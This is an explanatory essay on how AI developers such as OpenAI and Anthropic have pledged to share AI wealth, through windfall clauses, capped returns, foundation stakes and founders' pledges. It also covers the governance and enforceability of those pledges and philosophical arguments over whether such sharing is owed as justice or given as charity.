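# Private Benevolence or Public Entitlement: Who Owes Whom in Sharing the Gains from Transformative AI

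## What have AI developers promised to share, and what is in dispute?

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have promised to share part of the money they expect it to make. Some wrote the promise into corporate documents, and some founders have made personal promises. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, discussed giving company shares to the US government. A benefit-sharing pledge is any such promise by a developer or founder, whether or not a court could enforce it.

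The pledges depend on a forecast that a company might earn a windfall by building transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) defines a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The companies that have pledged most are still far from earning such profits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lost $1.26 billion from operations on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a securities filing cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026).

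O'Keefe and colleagues gave four reasons for sharing a windfall. First, automation may put people out of work or push down their wages. Second, it tends to raise the income of those who own capital, and ownership is highly concentrated. Third, households that keep their standard of living are less likely to back drastic political responses. Fourth, a public commitment would strengthen the norm of building AI for the common good. All four concern the good effects that sharing would have. The idea that the public might already have some claim on the money appears only in the paper's conclusion, in a remark that humanity at large will have borne the risks along the way.

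### The main kinds of promise

The earliest arrangement is the capped return. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and assigned any excess to its nonprofit parent. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a second arrangement that year, the windfall clause, which commits a firm in advance to donating a large part of any windfall. A third gives a foundation shares in the company, so that its charitable budget grows with the business. The OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit parent, held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

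All of Anthropic's co-founders have also promised to donate 80% of their wealth, according to chief executive Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Developers and their leaders have paid for basic income trials, in which researchers give a sample of people regular cash and study what happens. The newest idea is to give a public fund equity in AI developers. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake and wants other developers to do the same, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50% public stake. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism for a public stake existed yet.

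Developers also recommend policies to governments, but these recommendations don't commit the developers or anyone else to pay. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* discusses OpenAI's call for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic published its own list in June 2026, suggesting basic income, sovereign wealth models and ways of sharing equity if unemployment reached an "unprecedented" level.

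### Gift or debt

AI developers describe these promises sometimes as duties and sometimes as charity. OpenAI's charter, which Lévesque quotes, contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee, looks after property or interests on another's behalf, and a trustee who pays the beneficiary is meeting an obligation. Yet in *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, used the word "philanthropic" to explain what the Foundation would do with its shares.

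Amodei's essay is ambiguous in the same way. Amodei writes that wealthy people "have an obligation to help". A passage that cyanbane reproduces in *soup of numbers and operations* describes the industrialists Rockefeller and Carnegie as feeling that society had contributed enormously to their success and that they needed to give back. Giving back implies having received something from others. A few lines later, Amodei urges those at the front of the AI boom to "give away" their wealth and power, a phrase people use for things that belong to them.

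Philosophers distinguish duties of beneficence from duties of justice. A duty of beneficence, or charity in everyday speech, is a duty to help others out of one's own resources. The giver has discretion over the recipients, amounts, conditions and timing. Someone who gives to a cancer hospital rather than a food bank has not wronged the food bank's clients. A duty of justice is a duty to give people what is rightfully theirs. They can claim it, and others may enforce the duty. A borrower who gives the repayment money to a deserving stranger still owes the lender.

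An entitlement is a claim that its holder can press as a right against someone who has a duty to meet it. Some entitlements are legal, some are moral, and many are both, such as a worker's claim to wages that an employer has withheld.

Sharing AI wealth can be obligatory even if it is charity. A billionaire who gave nothing might be failing in a serious duty. But if sharing is charity, no particular person could complain that the billionaire had kept something that belonged to that person.

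A promise can turn a gift into a debt. Signing a windfall clause would oblige a firm to hand over the money, so O'Keefe and colleagues write both of what a firm would "donate" and of what it would owe. That debt would arise from the signing. If the public already had a claim, the firm was never free to choose the percentage. Much of the disagreement about AI wealth is about whether such an earlier claim exists. Possible claims include compensation for the risks that developers impose on everyone and a share in the inherited human knowledge from which the systems learn.

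Legitimacy is the moral standing to make decisions for others, as distinct from making good decisions. A stranger who rearranges a family's finances lacks that standing, even if he does it brilliantly. O'Keefe and colleagues list legitimacy among the things to look for in whoever distributes a windfall, but they explain it as people feeling that the money is being spent fairly. That is public acceptance, which differs from legitimacy because people may be content with a decision-maker who has no standing or resent one who does.

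A decision has democratic authorization when the people it governs approve it, or approve the body that makes it, through fair and equal procedures. This is the most familiar source of legitimacy, but people dispute whether it is the only one. OpenAI's practice varies. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) invites others to choose among its ideas "through the democratic process". But Taylor simply announced two areas for the Foundation's first $25 billion, curing diseases and technical work on "AI resilience". Taylor said this built on the recommendations of a commission on the nonprofit's work, but such advice does not amount to democratic authorization.

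### Three questions

It helps to separate three questions: whether the developers owe this money to anyone, who may choose the recipients and the terms, and what authority the chooser has to do so.

Two examples show how the answers can differ. Suppose a factory poisons a town's wells, so its owner owes the residents compensation. The owner sets up a fund and decides alone who counts as harmed and how much each person gets. The residents have a right to this money, but neither they nor anyone else can hold the owner to account for how it is paid out. Now suppose a rich resident of the next town, who has harmed no one, leaves that town a million dollars without conditions, and the townspeople vote to spend it on a swimming pool. They had no right to the money, but they decided democratically how to use it.

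People can agree on who should choose the recipients of AI money but disagree about where the authority to choose comes from. Two people may both want a foundation's board to decide, one because the foundation owns the money, the other because a legislature has delegated the job to a competent body. They will disagree if the legislature tries to take the job back.

Complaints about the actual schemes are easier to understand when the questions are separated. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reported that Orson Aguilar, who runs the nonprofit LatinoProsperity, asked whether the OpenAI Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". (Altman is OpenAI's chief executive.) Aguilar's worry is about who decides how the money is used, and it would apply even if every dollar were a gift. More independent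 trustees might satisfy him, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks that half the company already belongs to the public.

The answers constrain one another to some extent. With an ordinary debt, the creditors are known, so nobody chooses who gets repaid. A debt to "all of humanity", if there is one, has about eight billion creditors and no agreed shares, so somebody would have to decide how to divide it even if the debt were certain.

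### A thousand dollars a year

Suppose a warehouse worker in Ohio learns that she will receive $1,000 a year from AI profits, but the payments stop after three years. The sum is modest for her, but paying it to everyone in the United States would cost roughly $340 billion a year, about twice the value of the OpenAI Foundation's entire holding at the end of 2025. What she can do when the payments stop depends on whether the promise was a company's announcement, a binding contract or charter, a foundation's grant, or a statute. The form does not settle whether anyone owed her the money, because a company can announce a payment it already owes and a legislature can grant money that nobody was owed.

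If the promise was (a), an announcement on the company's website, she can do very little. American courts do not generally enforce a promise to make a gift, because the recipient gave nothing in exchange. They make an exception for people who reasonably relied on a promise and suffered a loss as a result, so she might have a case if she had signed a more expensive lease because she expected the payments. She would have to persuade a judge that relying on a blog post was reasonable, and companies word such posts carefully. Even if she won, the court might award her only what she had lost. Otherwise she can complain in public and stop using the product. A founder's personal pledge usually leaves her in the same position. The best-known precedent is the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise to give most of their wealth to charity. Critics say that many signers have yet to follow through,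 as Fortune (2026) noted in its report on the Anthropic founders.

With (b), a contract or charter, she can sue and a court can order payment if the company signed a contract with her, or signed one with somebody else that was clearly meant to give her a right to the money. She has no such right if she merely happens to benefit from the contract. A windfall clause could give her that right or only an incidental benefit, depending on how the lawyers drafted it.

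A corporate charter gives the warehouse worker an even weaker claim. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. But only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors strike that balance, and the intended beneficiaries cannot. State attorneys general have more leverage, at least where a charity is involved. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before letting OpenAI restructure in 2025, according to a count by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. The worker can ask an attorney general to act but can't require it. The parties to a document can often change it, so she should also read the amendment clause. OpenAI's *Our structure* records that all shareholders now hold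 the same ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company without a cap.

Under (c), the money came from a foundation, probably through another organization. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation picked 163 nonprofits to share $50 million, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). If one of them had been paying her and the Foundation broke a signed grant agreement, the nonprofit could demand the missing instalments, but she could not. When the agreement ran out, the Foundation could decline to renew it without owing anyone a reason. An attorney general can step in if a charity's directors divert its money to private ends, but directors are free to decide that malaria research matters more than $1,000 for people in Ohio. She can ask the nonprofit to apply again or to look for another funder.

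A statute, form (d), puts her in the strongest position. She can ask the agency for its reasons, appeal, and go to court, and if she meets the conditions in the law, a judge can order the agency to pay. The official who handles her file may not decide that somebody else deserves the money more. However, she cannot stop the legislature from changing the law. Exploring ChatGPT's *OpenAI's Bizarre Master Plan*, citing CNN, reports that the model for OpenAI's public stake is Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. In 2016 the state's governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017, in *Wielechowski v. State*, because the dividend depended on a yearly budget decision like other state spending. Alaskans who objected could still vote for different state officials.

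A US statute could leave out someone in Nairobi altogether, however much AI had changed her working life, and she could not vote against the people who wrote it. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be preferable overall, but they count the ability to pay people across borders as a primary advantage of a private clause over most current taxes.

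## How do windfall clauses and capped returns work, and what has become of them?

Windfall clauses and capped returns both set in advance how much of an AI company's gains will go to other people. A windfall clause takes part of the company's yearly profit, while a cap limits how much investors can take out. No leading developer has announced signing a windfall clause, and OpenAI removed its cap on returns after six years.

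### The windfall clause

O'Keefe and colleagues set out the clause at length in a 2020 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which OpenAI helped to fund. A firm that signs makes a contract with a distributor, an organization that will receive the money and spend it for the common good. Each year the firm compares its pre-tax profit with gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces that year. The larger the ratio, the more it owes, through brackets like those of an income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as an illustration:

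| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm owes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. In the worked example, a firm earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% ($24.12 billion) on the next $2.412 trillion, which brings its profit to 1% of world output, and 20% ($464 billion) on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the firm's profit.

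The brackets are tied to world output because a profit that looks like a windfall today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. Each higher rate applies only to profit above its threshold, so a firm never loses money by earning more. The 1% bracket raises little. O'Keefe and colleagues included it mainly because small early payments would test the system while the stakes were low and make it harder for a firm to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

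The thresholds are very high. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of gross world product, so Apple would have owed nothing. The oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm at the time whose profit reached the 1% bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that would have reached the 20% bracket.

American company directors must act in the company's interest, and a promise to give away half a trillion dollars a year is hard to reconcile with that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts judge a business decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. They suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion, and that if it succeeds it will owe $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Because money due decades from now is worth much less today, they discount the payments at 10% a year, which gives a total present value of $64.934 billion.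 With a 1% chance of having to pay, the expected cost is $649.34 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave in cash that year.

The discounting appears to contain an error. The $64.934 billion figure comes from taking 10% off the value 41 times, whereas the standard method divides by 1.1 each time. The standard method gives about $98 billion, which makes the expected cost about $980 million, or 2.4 times Gilead's donations. The argument still holds, because the clause's figure covers all future payments while Gilead's covers one year.

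O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, then valued at about $100 million, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay if the directors had known how much the options would earn, but it was reasonable given what they knew.

By the same reasoning, the clause becomes harder to sign as a windfall becomes more likely. If a firm thinks it has a 20% chance of earning the same profits starting ten years from now, the standard method puts the expected cost of signing at about $376 billion. Its directors could still cite goodwill, easier recruitment and friendlier governments, which O'Keefe and colleagues list among the benefits of signing, but those benefits would have to be very large to justify the cost. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have somewhat more freedom to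 sign.

### Too late, or too easy to avoid?

One criticism of the clause is that it acts only after wealth has concentrated. In the 2060 economy, a firm earning $2.68 trillion a year, or 1% of world output, would owe 0.9% of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that concentrated wealth can bring concentrated political power, and a firm of that size would have had years to build such power before the 20% rate applied. The clause also counts only profit, although founders and investors can grow rich from rising share prices while a company makes losses. Lévesque notes that AI companies reach very high valuations even though they are often unprofitable.

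Defenders of the clause reply that when a firm makes the promise matters more than when it pays. A firm signs while it is still unsure of winning, and O'Keefe and colleagues think people bargain better in calm conditions than when some are very rich and others resentful. They don't present the clause as a substitute for taxes, which could start much earlier, and they suggest that a contract could relieve the firm if its tax and clause payments together passed some reasonable limit. This is a fair defense of having a clause, but it still leaves governments to share any gains that come before the windfall.

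A second criticism is that firms would evade the clause. A company could move profit into an affiliate that never signed, or spend so heavily that little profit remained. O'Keefe and colleagues would require consolidated accounts, which combine the results of a whole corporate group, and would write the contract to cover affiliates. Some familiar tax tricks, such as shifting profit from California to Ireland, would also fail because they don't change a company's worldwide profit. Heavy spending is harder to police, because a data center may be a sensible investment or a way of keeping profit down. But the firm would still keep at least half of every extra dollar of profit, so wasting money to avoid the clause would usually cost it more than paying. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a contract alone probably can't stop a firm determined to flout it.

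As the other party to the contract, the distributor could enforce the clause or agree with the firm to change the terms. A distributor that expected all its money from one company might find it hard to refuse changes the company asked for, unless the contract gave someone else a say.

### OpenAI's cap

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise more money than donors would give. The subsidiary capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to set lower caps for later investors. The nonprofit would get nothing if the company did merely well, and almost everything if it came to dominate the world economy.

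OpenAI later loosened the limit. The Economist reported in 2023 that the company had agreed to let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would have grown to about 620-fold by 2035 and more than 3,800-fold by 2045.

OpenAI then dropped the caps. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the company said it needed more flexibility to raise the billions that its data centers would cost. In October 2025, it restructured and replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Taylor announced that the foundation would get more if the company reached a certain valuation.

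The cap was a term in an agreement between OpenAI and its investors. The nonprofit could insist on it, and a state attorney general could step in if the nonprofit gave away something valuable for too little. But the nonprofit's board and the investors could also renegotiate it, and they did. The public, for whose benefit the nonprofit would have held the returns above the cap, was not a party to the agreement.

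### A cap compared with a 26% stake

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps entitled investors to a combined $1 trillion. The nonprofit would then have received any value above $1 trillion under the caps, whereas its shares entitle it to 26% of the company's total value.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
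|---|---|---|
| $0.85 trillion | nothing | $0.22 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The shares are plainly better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is worth about $850 billion, its valuation in 2026 news reports, but much worse in the futures that the cap was designed for. The nonprofit could not know in 2025 which future it would get, so the fair comparison is between expected values. If the company ends up worth either $850 billion or $10 trillion, the capped arrangement has the higher expected value for the nonprofit when the chance of $10 trillion is above roughly 3.3%. OpenAI's leaders, who expect AI to transform the economy, would presumably put the chance higher.

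Two things weaken this case for the cap. If the caps really rose by 20% a year, the investors' $1 trillion would grow to about $7.4 trillion in eleven years, and the two arrangements would then pay the nonprofit about the same if the company were worth $10 trillion. After that, the shares would pay it more. The comparison also assumes OpenAI would become equally valuable either way. If investors would not have paid for the data centers under a cap, the $10 trillion company might never have existed. OpenAI had raised a lot of money with the caps in place, but that doesn't prove it could have raised the much larger sums it wanted next.

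A charity can also sell some of its shares this year, whereas a claim on profits beyond a distant cap may produce nothing for decades. Taylor described the restructuring as giving the nonprofit a path to major resources before artificial general intelligence arrives. This timing matters if the people AI harms will need help early, but only if the nonprofit sells shares and spends the proceeds.

### What the attorneys general required

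OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, used their authority under charity law to object, and the company agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", so an attorney general elected in a state of about a million people was negotiating on behalf of everyone in the world.

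The Foundation's control rests on special Class N stock, separate from its 26% stake. While it holds this stock, it alone can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain notes that this power isn't exclusive. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public purpose, to sell itself or to give other shareholders a vote on directors. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) point out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still choose the board. So it can't justify keeping its money by saying it needs the shares to keep control.

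The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. The company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

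The Foundation must notify the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction of its Class N rights. That gives the state time to go to court, but the Foundation does not need the state's consent. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

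A member of the public therefore has nothing to enforce, and even the attorney general would find little in the memorandum about how the money should be shared. Most of its terms protect the Foundation's control of the company and the safety of its products. None of its 28 paragraphs sets an amount or a deadline for the Foundation's giving, and the document does not mention the $25 billion that OpenAI publicly promised the next day.

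The attorneys general examined whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis as its own financial adviser. One of California's conditions for not objecting was that the deal be financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit, and the state relied on information from OpenAI and its advisers. Neither state's announcement or memorandum included a comparison of the 26% stake with the capped arrangement it replaced.

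### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. An agreement with Delaware and California required at least two directors to serve only the Foundation within a year. The first was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The second was the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. They are two of 11 directors, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement.

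The overlap matters for sharing as well as for safety. Suppose the Foundation considers selling $20 billion of shares to pay for medical research. A sale that big might push down the share price just when the company wants to raise capital. Nine of the 11 people deciding would owe duties to both organizations. The company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers train them on those duties every year, and attendance is mandatory. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, critics contrast the Foundation with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Danish foundation behind the drug company of the same name. The Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large grants on a predictable schedule.

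The overlap has some merit. Directors who know the company's plans can supervise it better than outsiders who see only what managers choose to show them, and the mission covers how OpenAI builds AI as well as how the Foundation spends money. But the overlap helps only if the directors use what they know. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found early signs that the Foundation was exercising less oversight than the agreements intended and might lack the staff to do more. That judgment is tentative because, as the report noted, much of the relevant information was not public.

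Bracy and Aguilar report that California's attorney general confirmed a continuing investigation into OpenAI. Elon Musk, an early funder, also sued the company, alleging that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission for profit, and the case went to trial in 2026. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, documents disclosed in the suit showed that Altman held personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. As of October 2026, the suit had not undone the restructuring, and the Foundation still controlled a public benefit corporation with uncapped shares.

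### What the Foundation has given

The nonprofit gave away little while the cap was in place. Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved its work into the subsidiary. In 2024 the nonprofit made $7.6 million in grants and received $4,433 in contributions.

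The restructuring greatly increased the nonprofit's assets. The nonprofit began 2025 with $14 million, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained in December 2026, as reported by Νιάκα (2026) in *OpenAI Foundation*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), drawing on the same figures, reports that by the end of the year it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. It gave about $41 million in grants that year to more than 200 organizations, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the year's end.

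The ratio is a poor guide to how generous the Foundation will be, because it had owned the shares for only about two months. Its later spending is better evidence. In March, Taylor (2026) announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on disease research, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. It was on course to do so by December, when it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

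Even so, $1 billion is only 0.6% of the Foundation's $167 billion in shares. If the shares gain more than 0.6% in a year, the Foundation will end the year richer despite giving that amount away. The $1 billion includes early spending towards the $25 billion commitment, for which Beaty notes that OpenAI set no time frame. At $1 billion a year, meeting that commitment would take 25 years.

A new foundation has good reasons to build up its giving over a few years, but they don't explain why the $25 billion has no date. This one was still looking for an executive director in March, and its head of life sciences had overseen a little more than $500 million of grants in his previous job. Staff who have to spend billions before they know a field can waste much of the money. Waiting may also leave more to give if OpenAI's shares keep rising, though the shares could fall, and a grant in 2040 won't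 help someone who loses a job in 2027.

The OpenAI Foundation does not have to pay out a minimum amount each year. A private foundation must generally distribute about 5% of its investment assets annually, under rules that date back to a 1969 tax law. On a holding of $167 billion, that would be about $8.4 billion. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so the requirement doesn't apply to it. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains why it kept this status after the restructuring and raises concerns about some of the rules for both kinds of charity.

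An attorney general could still sue if the Foundation's directors abandoned its charitable purpose, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Slow spending is much harder to challenge, because that purpose is so broad that controlling the company may itself count as pursuing it. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, similarly told Beaty that whether OpenAI's products serve humanity is as important a question as where the money goes. This breadth is a problem for anyone hoping for a share of the money, because the board could announce next year that the $25 billion will take until 2060 to spend, and no recipient could hold it to an earlier date.

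### Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledges

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns. It relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors but has no fund to distribute. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares, so that they have less reason to put the share price ahead of the company's public purpose.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Fortune reported that month that, under the company's dual-class structure, a single share owned through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the board seats that the trust fills. This control ends if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's own power has no end date, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's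 terms without the trustees' consent. Under the arrangement it described, the company and groups of long-standing shareholders with large holdings could enforce the trust, but the people it is meant to benefit could not.

Lévesque argues that these differences in structure have mattered little, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all put money ahead of mission when the two conflict. OpenAI's history supports much of this, since it dropped its cap on returns when the cap made fundraising harder. But OpenAI also tried to free its business from the nonprofit's control and failed, because the nonprofit's legal form gave two attorneys general the power to object. An ordinary company that broke a similar promise would not have faced that obstacle.

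Anthropic's plan for sharing wealth rests on the founders' pledges to donate 80% of their equity. Because their voting power comes from the single share, they can donate their other shares without losing control. The Foundation's Class N stock likewise lets the people in charge of OpenAI give up most of the money while keeping control. Founders often delay giving for fear of losing their company, and these share structures remove that excuse.

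Describing the pledges in a securities filing puts them on record, but doesn't by itself give any charity or person a right to enforce them. A founder could fully honor their pledge by giving the shares to a foundation they run.

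## Is sharing AI wealth owed as a matter of justice, or is it charity?

A founder who pledges 80% of a fortune usually decides where the money goes. That seems natural if the fortune belongs to the founder, but odd if part of it belongs to someone else. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, mostly with rich individuals and the poor in mind, but many of their arguments also apply to AI developers.

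### Kant and Mill on two kinds of duty

Immanuel Kant tested the principle behind an action by asking whether everyone could act on it. Radovanović (2022), in *Kant's Moral Theory as a Guide in Philanthropy*, explains how this test produces two kinds of duty. Suppose someone borrows money with a promise he doesn't mean to keep. If everyone did this, nobby would believe such promises and borrowing this way would be impossible, so the principle contradicts itself. Kant concluded that not making false promises is a perfect duty, one that leaves no room for choice. A world in which nobody helps anybody is conceivable, but no rational person could want it, because everyone has goals that depend on other people's help. Helping is therefore an imperfect duty. People must make the happiness of others one of their aims, but they have latitude over whom to help, how and how much.

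In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant also separated the duties that others may enforce from those they may not. In his example, a creditor has the right to force a debtor to pay, not just to appeal to the debtor's conscience. But nobody can force a person to care about the happiness of others, because force changes what people do and not what they aim at. This distinction doesn't exactly match the one between perfect and imperfect duties. Kant thought people had a perfect duty not to kill themselves, for example, but that they didn't owe this duty to anyone else.

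John Stuart Mill used rights to distinguish justice from charity. In chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism*, he wrote that every injustice involves "some assignable person who is wronged", meaning somebody who can be identified. People must practice charity too, but not towards anyone in particular or at any set time, so nobody has a right to it. Mill still considered charity a duty, and he held that any moral duty may be exacted like a debt, if not by law then by public opinion or the person's own conscience.

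### What depends on the answer

Suppose a founder gives $8 billion to malaria research and nothing to a call-center worker in Manila who lost her job to the founder's product. If the money was the founder's own, the researchers have reason to be grateful, and the founder has not wronged the worker.

If the founder owed her some of the money, the founder wronged her by not paying her before funding any research. A state could in principle have enforced the payment, and she would have had no reason to be grateful for it.

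Kant took the question of gratitude seriously. He complained about people who would do anything for a humble petitioner but didn't want to be bound by anyone's rights. What belongs to me, he wrote, "must not be accorded to me merely as something I beg for". *What Properly Belongs to Me* (Allais, 2014) compares this to a thief who returns a little of what he stole. The victim is better off than if the thief had kept everything, but the thief misrepresents what happened if he presents the money as a gift.

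The contrast between justice and charity is less clear in practice. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a traveler lies injured by the road and two people pass by before a third stops to help. Gardner (2000) argues in *The Virtue of Charity and its Foils* that the passers-by had a duty of charity as definite as any duty could be, because it was to help this man at this moment. Gardner even thinks the traveler had a right to their charity.

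Duties of justice can also leave some choice. In *Justice and Beneficence*, Gilabert imagines that Gillian has a duty of justice to help at least one of three destitute people. She may choose which, and the others can't complain that she chose someone else. But she would wrong any of them she never considered, and all three if she helped nobody.

Whether a duty may be enforced isn't a perfect guide to whether it is one of justice or charity either. Gilabert notes that governments tax people to fund opera houses, although nobody has a right to opera, and that some people think racist speech is unjust but don't want the state to punish it. He defines duties of justice as duties that secure important goods to which people are entitled, and that others may enforce unless enforcement would be unreasonably burdensome or wouldn't help.

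Ownership of the money is a better test of whether developers' giving is charity or a debt than their choice over the recipients or a government's right to tax them. Neither of those facts settles the question by itself. Valentini points out in *Justice, Charity, and Disaster Relief* that we must work out what justice requires before we can tell whether people are giving away their own resources.

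### Kant's doubt about generous people

Kant questioned whether a rich man's help to the needy is really beneficence. The means to give, he wrote, mostly come from some people being "favoured through the injustice of government", which leaves others in need of help. In his lectures he went further and said that there would be no rich or poor if nobody took more of the goods of life than anyone else.

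An essay in Cato Unbound's *Kant versus Classical Liberal Justice* (2016) objects that the lecture treats wealth as a fixed quantity, so that one person's gain must be another's loss. This is a good objection, and it matters for AI because a company that builds a tool for discovering drugs can create wealth that nobody had before. But the lecture's point about unjust government doesn't depend on wealth being fixed, since laws can unfairly favor some people even while the economy grows, for instance by protecting a monopoly. A critic of a particular fortune would still have to identify the injustice and estimate how much of the fortune came from it.

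Allais argues that on Kant's view, a destitute person is entitled to public relief, but not to a share of any particular rich person's property. Private giving can reduce the need, and Allais thinks it is better than keeping everything, but it doesn't give people what they are entitled to. Only public provision does that, partly because it frees them from depending on a donor's choices.

### Cordelli's argument

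The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli, in *The Problem With Discretionary Philanthropy*, makes a more systematic case that rich donors are often paying a debt. It has five steps:

1. Donors may follow their own tastes only if they fully own what they give.
2. People fully own what they have only where just institutions have collected fair taxes and provided what everyone is entitled to.
3. Countries such as the United States and Britain don't have such institutions. They rely partly on private money for basic education and health care.
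4. Rich citizens benefit from this failure or share responsibility for it, so they owe reparation to fellow citizens who go without.
5. People who are repaying a debt should not let their own tastes decide where the money goes.

Cordelli writes that "debtors cannot be choosers." This is clearly right about someone who owes a definite sum to a definite person, but only for the sum owed. Someone who has $1,000 and owes $100 may do as they like with the other $900. People can also have some discretion over money that isn't theirs, as a charity's trustees do when they choose among recipients. Cordelli could accept this, because she objects to choosing for personal reasons, such as a donor's life history or attachments, and trustees are supposed to act on the charity's purpose.

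The idea that ownership depends on just institutions is more controversial. Cordelli takes it from John Rawls, who held that citizens rightfully own what just institutions leave them with. According to Allais, Kant similarly believed that people who merely control land or goods have a provisional right to them, which becomes conclusive only in a state that also guarantees relief from absolute poverty.

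A critic could reply that this argument proves too much, because if unjust institutions cast doubt on a founder's claim to shares, they also cast doubt on a nurse's claim to wages. The natural answer is that the nurse probably has no more than fair institutions would have left her. That is reasonable, but it changes the question from whether the founder owns the fortune to how much of it exceeds a fair share. Showing who should have the excess takes a further argument.

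Cordelli's claim that existing institutions are unjust depends on what justice requires. Many Americans go without adequate health care, but a libertarian may think that the government owes them none and already taxes too much. Cordelli's argument also covers only fellow citizens, which is a serious gap when the companies say they are working for all of humanity. The worker in Manila would need a different argument, such as Gilabert's view that people can have some claims of justice simply as human beings.

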